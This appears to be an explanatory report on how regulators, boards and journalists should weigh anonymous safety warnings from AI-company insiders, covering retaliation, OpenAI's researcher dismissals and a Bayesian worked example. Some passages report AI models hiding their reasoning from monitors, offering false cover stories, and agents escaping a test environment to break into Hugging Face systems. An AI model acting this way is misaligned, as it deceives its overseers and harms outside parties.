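# How much weight to give anonymous safety concerns from insiders at AI developers

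## What an anonymous insider concern contains and who receives it

An anonymous insider concern is a safety warning from a current or former worker at a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) that reaches its recipient without the worker's name. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train very large models and test them for dangerous abilities before release. Outsiders see little of that testing, so employees are often the only people who can notice that something has gone wrong. Many of them withhold their names, mainly for fear of losing a job or shares. The recipient then has to decide how far to believe the warning and what action it justifies.

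The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They say many employees no longer believe that the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

In a simple, invented case, a regulator receives an unsigned message alleging that somebody at an AI developer altered the result of a dangerous-capability test (a test of whether a model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon) before the company released the model. The writer heard this from another person. The message does not say who altered the result or who told the writer.

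### Two kinds of missing name

*Whistle-blowing systems and protections*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), distinguishes types of report by what the recipient knows. The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name and keeps it from others, unless the reporter consents or the law compels disclosure. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. A pseudonymous report is an anonymous report whose author keeps a lasting handle, such as a numbered inbox, and can answer questions through it.

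The European Union's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, has a channel for anonymous concerns. It opened at the end of November 2025 to people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents and answer follow-up questions through the secure inbox of the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* while remaining anonymous. The office also takes complaints from downstream providers (companies that build products on another firm's model), but the Commission requires a name and contact details from them so that it can assess the complaint properly.

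The same source can be confidential to one recipient and anonymous to another. Journalists usually know who their "anonymous sources" are, but a regulator who reads the article does not. Confidentiality also weakens as more people learn of a report, and Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that the content may reveal the author anyway.

A reporter may know who did what the report describes, who saw it or who passed on the story, and leave those names out. These withheld identities hinder an investigator in a different way from not knowing who wrote the report.

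Investigators usually cannot go back to the sender of an anonymous report for clarification, according to Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting*. Suppose a message reads only "someone changed the new model's biology score", and the company ran four biology tests. If the sender can't be reached, the investigator can't ask which test they meant, or find out whether they had access to the scores or also wrote a second message that arrived a week later and seems to confirm the first.

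Suppose an engineer writes to the company's board under her own name. She says that someone on the testing team changed the score and that a colleague showed her, but she won't name either person. The board can question her, but it can't reach the colleague, and it has to treat everyone who could edit the file as a suspect. It may even unknowingly assign the inquiry to the manager who made the change. The message in the invented case leaves out both the sender's name and the names of the people it describes.

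### Facts, predictions and judgements

What a message contains matters at least as much as the names it leaves out. Some concerns are about past events, such as an altered test result, which can be checked and probably left a record. Others are predictions ("the next model will escape its controls") or judgements ("the leadership cares too little about safety").

The concerns that Mills collected include claims of fact, predictions and judgements. Sources made a claim of fact about test records when they said that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning from human monitors or supplied a false "cover story". One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees judged that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks.

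A claim is uncorroborated until evidence independent of the reporter supports it. For a factual claim, that evidence can be a log, an earlier version of the results file, or a second witness to the event.

A predicted event has left no such trace because it hasn't happened yet. An investigator can check the premises, for instance whether the current model has tried to get round its controls in tests, and can ask whether other specialists reach the same forecast from their own evidence. The forecast may still be wrong even if every premise is true.

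When a concern is a judgement, it is possible to check the conduct it is based on, such as budgets, or launches that went ahead over written objections. But the judgement also depends on a standard of how much care is enough, and two honest people with the same documents can disagree about that. For example, in their replies to Axios, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. An employee who thinks the executives are out of touch could accept both statements and keep her opinion.

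Anyone who receives a prediction or a judgement should first ask what the author saw that led to it, because some are based on a checkable fact and others only on a mood.

### Firsthand and secondhand knowledge

The basis of knowledge is how the reporter learned of what they are reporting, whether by seeing it, reading a document, or hearing about it from someone else. A person who watched a colleague overwrite a score has firsthand knowledge, while a person who heard about it over lunch has secondhand knowledge, which includes any mistakes the first teller made. Documents are somewhat different, since an investigator can often authenticate one without knowing who handed it over.

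Press descriptions of anonymous sources can blur the difference between witnessing something and hearing about it. Mills attributes the main claim to sources "familiar with the internal debates", which could mean people who took part in the debates or people who heard about them. Other sources have "direct knowledge of the implications of releasing these models". That sounds firmer, but the models had not been released, so these sources can have seen the tests at most.

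Secondhand claims also spread as colleagues repeat them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one unnamed colleague responded in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". That is decent evidence that the view was widespread at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that the view is correct than the number of people suggests, because they had been talking to one another. Because Coxon gave his name, the public could question him, but they still could not verify his judgement by looking it up.

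In the invented case, the writer makes a factual claim based on secondhand information. If the regulator could learn only one of the missing names, the source's name would probably be more useful than the writer's, because the source may have seen the change.

### Recipients and their powers

How much of this anyone can sort out depends on who opens the message.

| Recipient | Means of checking a claim | Main limit |
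|---|---|---|
| Company board | Can order staff to produce test records and give interviews | Depends on managers who may be involved |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and answers where a statute allows it | Usually needs a suspected breach within its remit |
| Outside evaluator | Can rerun tests and judge whether a result is plausible | Needs the developer's permission and access to the model |
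| Legislature | Can hold hearings; a committee with subpoena power can compel evidence | Individual members can only ask |
| Journalist | Can look for more sources and documents and put the claim to the company | Cannot compel anyone |

Outside evaluators face a serious limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer depend on what its staff are allowed to tell them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information,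 an accusation they dispute, and that one of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. The article also cites a complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and argue from their side.

Journalists have the weakest powers in the table, but they can prompt the stronger recipients to act. According to UNODC's 2015 guide to protecting people who report, some anti-corruption authorities monitor the press for signs of wrongdoing and open inquiries on that basis. In a 1999 study by Rothschild and Miethe, cited in the guide, 44 per cent of people who had reported to an authority or the media thought that their organisation changed its practices as a result, compared with 27 per cent of those who had reported to their employer. These figures are based on the impressions of the people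 who reported, and those who report externally may bring graver or better-documented cases, so the gap does not prove that reporting externally made the difference.

### What is particular to AI developers

Most of this would apply equally to a hospital or a bank. Three features of AI developers make the recipient's task harder.

Insiders often work in small teams, so the details they report can help identify them. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011), a draft glossary for internet engineers, treats a person as anonymous if an observer cannot pick them out within a set of people, called the "anonymity set". Each detail in a message shrinks that set. Suppose the developer in the invented case employs 3,000 people, and forty of them could open the results file. If the message gives the original test score, it probably came from one of those forty. If it also mentions what the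 team leader said when the score came in, the set shrinks to the people who were in the room, perhaps five.

Teams at AI developers can be very small. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes a seven-person team at OpenAI and a safety organisation at xAI that had two or three people for most of 2025. It also includes a report that OpenAI's security staff built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and fed it news articles to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. An insider who knows of such a tool will leave out the details that a regulator needs. A company can also misidentify the person who raised a concern, which is why UNODC's *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025) recommends that the law protect colleagues whom an employer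 mistakes for the reporter.

Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* acknowledges that anonymity is hard to keep when only a few people know the information. That is also a reason to listen to those people, because nobody else can report what they know. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about an official who passed letters to the press, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that disclosure may deserve protection where the employee is the only person, or one of very few, who knows what is happening.

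The evidence is also secret. Many of the concerns in the Axios story are about unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run without the developer's consent. The logs belong to the company, and an employee who copies them may breach a confidentiality agreement. A message without attachments may therefore come from a careful witness as easily as from someone who has no evidence.

Finally, the reported conduct may be legal. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy clearly creates a risk, but it may violate no existing law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A regulator can confirm the claim and still have no rule to apply. UNODC found the same problem outside AI, where several states with narrow whistleblower laws reported that the laws left out harmful conduct that was not criminal. UNODC's model law covers "potential wrongdoing" as well as actual wrongdoing.

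### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it centres on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

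Seven of the letter's 13 signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and earlier at Anthropic, was the only named signatory listed as a current employee. The other six signed as "Anonymous" and were listed as two former OpenAI employees and four current ones, who were the only signatories still working there. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

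Among other commitments, the signatories asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not define "verifiably", but most likely meant that employees should be able to check for themselves that the company cannot trace them. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", but staff who use a company's own hotline have to trust its assurance that they are anonymous. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate process first once one existed, but said they should remain free to take concerns to the public until then.

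The letter did not allege that anyone had skipped a test or altered a result. Its six anonymous signatures were evidence of fear among OpenAI's staff, but they gave an investigator nothing to check about the company's models.

### Sixteen anonymous cases

More specific claims came later, mostly through the press. AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. AIWI's *Case Studies* also covers six cases with named whistleblowers. All were selected from more than 70 cases found in a wider search. The compilers used public material such as news articles and hearing records, and did not contact the companies. In the case list, seven of the 16 safety cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, but AIWI's summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI.

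This report uses "anonymous" and "safety" loosely. Most of the sources spoke to journalists who presumably knew who they were, so their reports were confidential rather than strictly anonymous, and a few people in the cases are named. One of the cases is about stalled financing for OpenAI's data centres.

Many of the claims are factual and can be checked, and some of these come from people with firsthand knowledge. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, one of whom had tested its o3 model, said that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. AIWI records that METR, an outside evaluator, corroborated this. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. In the Meta case, an unnamed employee was the source for a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed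 that the document was real and revised it, after which the employee's identity hardly mattered in judging the claim.

AIWI also credits the disclosures with consequences that are harder to trace to them. For example, French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts, but the timing does not show that the article caused the raid. The collection also cannot be used to calculate a substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that an investigation found to be at least partly correct. It contains only concerns that a journalist thought strong enough to print, and nobody has counted the rest.

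## Fear of retaliation as a reason for withholding names

The usual defence of an unnamed report is that its author was afraid. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, legal threat, loss of equity or any other harm that an employer imposes because someone reported. If employers often do this, an honest witness has a strong reason to hide, and the recipient learns little from the missing name. The argument has five steps:

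1. Employers often retaliate against people who report wrongdoing.
2. Staff at AI developers have good reason to fear the same treatment.
3. The law leaves gaps that keep the fear alive.
4. Withholding a name makes retaliation less likely.
5. So a missing name should not, by itself, count against a report.

The evidence is uneven. A good deal of it concerns one company, OpenAI, and much less concerns the rest of the industry.

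### How often employers retaliate

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at what happens to people who report. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, and typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

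Of these 30 people, 17 to 20 (57 to 67 per cent) suffered retaliation. The range allows for cases in which the record was unclear. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20 to 30 per cent. At least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of roughly half, but helped those of at least 17 per cent.

These figures are not a reliable guide to the odds an individual employee at an AI developer would face. Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small and contains only well-known cases in which the report succeeded. Selecting well-known cases probably raises the rate, because a dismissal attracts more attention than a manager quietly fixing the problem. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear, so it can't be used to estimate how many reports fear prevents. At least 43 per cent of the people in the sample feared retaliation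 but reported anyway.

A survey would give a better estimate of how often retaliation happens if it started with a random sample of employees, asked which of them had reported misconduct, and then asked what followed. That would include people who reported misconduct and saw little happen afterward. The survey would still measure perceived retaliation, because the answers would depend partly on each person's opinion of why, for example, they didn't get a promotion.

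Only four of the 30 people, or 13 per cent, sought anonymity, which is fewer than one might expect if they faced serious danger. Beri and Baker think the figure is low mostly because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous and so to appear in the sample, and partly because distress may have clouded people's judgement. Their retaliation rate therefore mainly describes people who did not seek anonymity. It supports the claim that signing a report is dangerous, but four anonymity-seekers are too few to show how much safer it is not to sign.

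### OpenAI's exit agreements and the dismissals of 2024

Beri and Baker expect reporting to be especially risky for people in AI. Staff at the top developers who lose their jobs give up very high pay, and the researchers form a small social circle, so a person who reports may also lose friends.

Part of the risk for OpenAI staff came from legal agreements. Non-disclosure agreements barred them from revealing company information, and non-disparagement agreements barred them from criticising the company. The second restriction can cover even an opinion that reveals no company information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024 and later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from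 OpenAI* describes how the agreements also discouraged staff from telling regulators what they knew.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers' July 2024 complaint asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate referred to OpenAI's "prior" agreements, so the terms had probably changed by then. But agreements like these can bind people who have already left, which may be why two of the letter's six anonymous signatories were former employees.

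In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. He disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

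Only people who have seen that document can judge between the two accounts. But even if OpenAI was right about the document, the dismissal gave any colleague who wanted a second opinion from an outside expert a reason to be careful.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more researchers, soon publicly identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety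 team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. A later Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the events. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the leaker, which he denies. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

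The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leadership on 8 October, along with their own posts. OpenAI replied on 9 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises the letter, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the reply.

| Point in dispute | The three researchers | OpenAI |
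|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They believe that OpenAI punished their safety work and used other reasons as a pretext | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; raising concerns had nothing to do with it |
| Leaks | They never gave confidential information to outsiders and were not The Information's source | An investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes |
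| Contact with outside safety groups | It was within their jobs, and they discussed it with board members and senior executives | Such contact is a core part of safety work, and OpenAI will bring in outside assessors |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff have become afraid to speak | Critical debate happens daily, and OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

Some details favour the researchers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and had given no particulars. Yet OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini's questions. Wang said she was told the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access, opened one message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman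 then told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If all of this is accurate, the company's case depends on conduct it has not described in public. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a normal policy, but it means outsiders can't test the accusation.

Other details favour OpenAI. It had a published article to investigate and other reasons to worry about secrets. According to the Free Press Journal, the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meetings. OpenAI had also tolerated a fair amount of open criticism, since all three researchers had voiced alarm publicly before the leak inquiry. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so.

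Both sides could also be partly wrong, since OpenAI could have dismissed innocent people without meaning to silence them. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation", carried out by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer.

It has not been established whether any of the three researchers passed on confidential information, what the further breach of trust was, or whether their views on safety influenced their dismissal. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026,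 *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). By the end of November, neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the researchers had become public.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over a different issue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the Hugging Face attack and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. A court could decide whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without examining why three researchers lost their jobs.

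For the argument from fear, OpenAI's motive for the firings matters less than what colleagues could see. They saw the company dismiss three prominent safety researchers without publicly explaining what the researchers had done. An employee who doesn't know which act led to a dismissal will avoid anything that might have, including things that OpenAI permits. A dismissal can therefore silence other people even when it was justified, which is why Zvi expected the firings to chill speech "no matter what happened". A detailed explanation, if OpenAI had a good one, would reduce the effect.

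It is harder to tell how far staff have fallen silent. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside parties or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute. More than two dozen people did speak to Axios for its November article, though they withheld their names.

None of this shows that staff at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI face the same danger. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", and said its employees should share information with them, except in a few categories such as model design. An Anthropic employee who speaks to METR within those limits has less to fear than Korbak had, because the company has said in advance what is allowed.

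### What legal protection and official channels leave open

Laws against retaliation protect only some of these insiders. Many of them cover a worker only if she reasonably believed that her employer was breaking the law, a gap that the "Right to Warn" letter criticized.

Motive is also hard to prove. A dismissed employee normally has to connect the dismissal to the report, while the employer holds most of the records and can usually point to some other fault, which is easy to find in a workplace with strict secrecy rules. Korbak and Wang could not have settled the matter with a dismissal letter, because the three say they never received a written explanation. Even a successful claim comes after the person has lost the job. Beri and Baker recommend that a future whistleblower office for AI enforce a ban on retaliation proactively, where possible, rather than leave each worker to seek a remedy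 afterwards.

A confidential channel could make up for some of this, but OpenAI's record on such channels is poor. Sam Altman, its chief executive, returned to the board in March 2024 after an inquiry into the events that had led the board to remove him. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with its investigators. A clean result from such an inquiry is weaker evidence, because frightened witnesses may not have spoken.

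In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company as "embedded assessors". They can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. Under that rule Apollo can't take a detailed confidential report from an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation.

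Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which also bar it from publishing information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The restriction is a sensible safeguard against rumour, but an employee whose only evidence is what she saw may decide that a journalist would be more useful to her.

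### How an employer can identify an unnamed author

Leaving out a name reduces the risk of retaliation only if the employer can't work out who wrote the report. All four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity had it for a time, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

Access logs are often the quickest way to find out who wrote an anonymous message. Company systems can record who opened, copied or printed a file, and when. Suppose the message in the invented case also mentions a planning document that sixty people opened. If only eight of those sixty are among the forty people with access to the results file, the author is probably one of the eight.

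Writing style can narrow the list further. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, compares habits that writers seldom think about, such as how often they use "however", where they put commas and which words they misspell. An employer can compare the message with years of each person's emails and chat messages. The method works better on a long letter with a short list of suspects than on two plain sentences that any of 3,000 people might have written. A reporter can ask a language model to rewrite the message in neutral prose, but if she uses a system that her employer runs, its logs may contain the draft.

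Details that only a few people know, such as a remark made in a small meeting, can identify an anonymous author without any technology. The most revealing detail may be a complaint that the company has already received. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside. If an engineer raises a concern with her manager and a regulator receives an anonymous message making the same point a month later, the manager can guess who sent it.

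Precautions can attract suspicion. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing Signal messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak called the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Once the messages are gone, they can't be used to establish whether anyone did something wrong.

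Anonymity may also shift the danger to someone else. If the three researchers are telling the truth, OpenAI's investigation fell on other people while whoever spoke to The Information stayed anonymous. That is a risk whenever an employer tries to identify the writer of an anonymous letter, as the chief executive of Barclays did.

For some people, giving a name is the safer choice. Beri and Baker point out that publicity can deter retaliation because everyone can see what the employer does next. Someone whose managers would quickly identify her gains little from anonymity and loses that protection. Withholding a name helps most when many people could have written the report and the author has not complained before.

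### Why reporters leave out other people's names

An engineer might sign her letter to the board but refuse to name the colleague who showed her an altered score. Fear of retaliation against herself can't explain that refusal. Each withheld name needs its own reason, which the recipient can ask for.

The engineer may be protecting a colleague who is a witness. He faces the same risk of retaliation and has not agreed to take it, so the decision is not hers to make. This is a strong reason to withhold his name while he still works there and depends on the people under investigation. It is much weaker if he has left and already spoken in public.

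An insider may withhold a colleague's name because she promised to. Perhaps he showed her the file only on that condition, and if insiders broke such promises freely, fewer colleagues would confide in them. But she can keep the promise and still ask him to speak. She may also have made it before she knew how serious the matter was, and a real danger to the public could outweigh it. If she won't even ask him, the board may fairly wonder how sure she is that he would support her account.

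An insider may also leave out a name because she doesn't know who was responsible. She may have seen that a score changed but not who changed it, or know that a manager approved the change but not whether he understood it. In that case, leaving out the name shows care, since a guess could harm an innocent person and misdirect the investigation. OpenAI's investigators, by contrast, told Balesni that Greenblatt was the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. Without proof, an insider does better to describe the act and say that she can't identify the person.

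Reporters may also withhold names for less creditable reasons. A reporter may be shielding a friend, or may have taken part herself, as 20 to 33 per cent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample had. The colleague she mentions may not exist. The omission looks the same in all these cases, but the explanations don't fit every omission equally well. Protecting a witness is a reason to leave out the witness's name, but not the name of the manager who changed the score.

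### Malice and unfairness to the accused

Critics of anonymous reporting say that it protects malicious people, who can lie to ruin a rival without risking their jobs and reputations as a named liar would. The objection has merit, because anything that protects an honest reporter from punishment also protects a dishonest one.

A person with a grudge can still make a true report, however. Beri and Baker studied only reports that succeeded, and found signs of a grudge in at least a third of cases and a moral motive in at least 87 per cent, so some people had both. Because the sample leaves out reports that failed, it can't show how many spiteful reports were false. Most of the people in it also gave their names, so it can't show how anonymity changes the mix of motives.

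An office can receive a great many tips without acting on most of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The other tips weren't necessarily lies, since a tip can be honest but too vague to use, or accurate but outside the programme's rules. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage to compliance as long as few of them lead to penalties. But they are considering regulated firms as a whole, and an individual manager can suffer badly from an accusation that ends in no penalty, especially if her colleagues hear about it.

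One complaint about anonymous accusations is that they are unfair to the accused. People who face an unnamed accuser can't show that the accuser has a grudge, was on leave that week or misread a file. They may not even know what they are supposed to have done. Korbak made much the same protest about his own dismissal, saying that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when. Anyone who finds that treatment unfair to a safety researcher should also find it unfair to an executive accused in an anonymous letter.

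Boards should limit what they do on the strength of an anonymous report alone. Such a report can justify checking the test records, because that does little harm to anyone. Before punishing a manager, the board should show her the evidence and let her reply. The evidence should be something she can contest without knowing who wrote the report, such as a file's version history. If the whole case depends on the word of someone who won't come forward, she can't contest it properly and the board should not punish her. Some guilty people will escape punishment as a result, and those who defend anonymous reports should accept that drawback.

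### Whether a missing name should count against a report

Fear of retaliation could well lead a sensible and honest employee to leave out her name, particularly at OpenAI, so a recipient who dismisses every unsigned report will dismiss some true ones. A recipient may still prefer a signed report, because the signer risks consequences if she is lying and can answer questions. An unsigned report lacks both advantages, even when the fear is reasonable. The loss is smaller when the reporter can answer questions through a secure inbox, or when the claim depends on a document that can be assessed without her help.

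A sympathetic recipient may mistake an insider's fear for a sign that the claim is true. An engineer who has misread a results file can be just as frightened as one who has read it correctly. Even actual retaliation proves little about the claim, because an employer may punish people whether they are right or wrong.

According to the House members' letter that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Fear of retaliation might explain why a person in that position would later speak only anonymously. The breach supports the warning itself, as do the signs of trouble in the preceding weeks that California accuses OpenAI of having ignored or missed.

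## How far one unsupported report should change a belief

The recipient of an anonymous report has to decide how much to believe it, though a missing name is not a sign of lying. Probability theory shows which facts the answer depends on, but reaching an answer requires real data.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

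odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### The invented case in numbers

The regulator in the invented case has an unsigned message alleging that somebody altered a dangerous-capability test result before a release. Suppose that before the message came, the regulator put the chance of such tampering at 10 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of someone sending such a message is 20 per cent if tampering has happened and 2 per cent if it hasn't, through a mistake or malice. The message is then 10 times as likely if tampering has happened, so the odds of tampering rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

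Out of 1,000 releases like this one, 100 would involve tampering, and 20 of those would lead to a message. The other 900 would be clean, but 2 per cent of them, or 18, would also lead to a message. So the regulator would receive 38 messages, and only 20 of them would be true. The share is this low, even though a message is ten times more likely if the claim is true, because clean releases are nine times as common as tampered ones.

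The message is also unsigned. Suppose 60 per cent of truthful reporters withhold their names, compared with 80 per cent of mistaken or malicious ones. Anonymity then multiplies the ratio by 60/80, or 0.75, which lowers the ratio to 7.5 and the probability to about 45 per cent.

| What the regulator receives | Chance if tampering happened | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
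|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any message alleging it | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| An unsigned message | 12% | 1.6% | 7.5 | 45% |
| A signed message | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | 69% |
| No message | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 8% |

If truthful reporters and others withhold their names equally often, anonymity should not affect how much a report is believed, even if nearly everyone withholds their name. If truthful reporters do so more often, perhaps because they know how serious the matter is and what their employer would do, an unsigned report deserves more belief than a signed one. If the earlier figures are reversed, so that 80 per cent of truthful reporters and 60 per cent of the others withhold their names, the probability that the report is true rises to about 60 per cent.

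In the last row of the table, hearing nothing lowers the regulator's estimate only from 10 to 8 per cent, because in this example most tampering goes unreported. If staff were more afraid to report, silence would be even weaker evidence that no tampering had occurred.

All these inputs are assumed. Nobody has measured how often AI developers alter test results, or how often their employees send false reports about it, and modest changes in either figure greatly change the result. If the starting probability is 1 per cent instead of 10, the first message raises the regulator's estimate to only 9 per cent instead of 53. If the starting probability stays at 10 per cent but the chance of a false message is 5 per cent instead of 2, the estimate rises to 31 per cent.

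A larger company is also more likely to produce a false message. If each of 3,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a mistaken message about testing in a given year, the company would produce at least one such message in about 95 per cent of years. The arrival of a message would then be almost no evidence of a problem, and the regulator would have to judge the message by its contents.

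### What raises or lowers the ratio

How an insider knows about a problem probably matters more than whether they sign their name. Suppose that of the 20 per cent chance of a true message, 8 points come from people who saw the change and 12 from people who heard about it. Of the 2 per cent chance of a false message, suppose only 0.2 points come from people who claim to have seen the change, since a false firsthand claim takes a lie or a serious misreading, while a story can become wrong in the retelling without anybody lying. A firsthand message then has a ratio of 40, which raises the regulator's belief to 82 per cent, compared with a ratio of about 6.7 and a belief of 43 per cent for a secondhand message.

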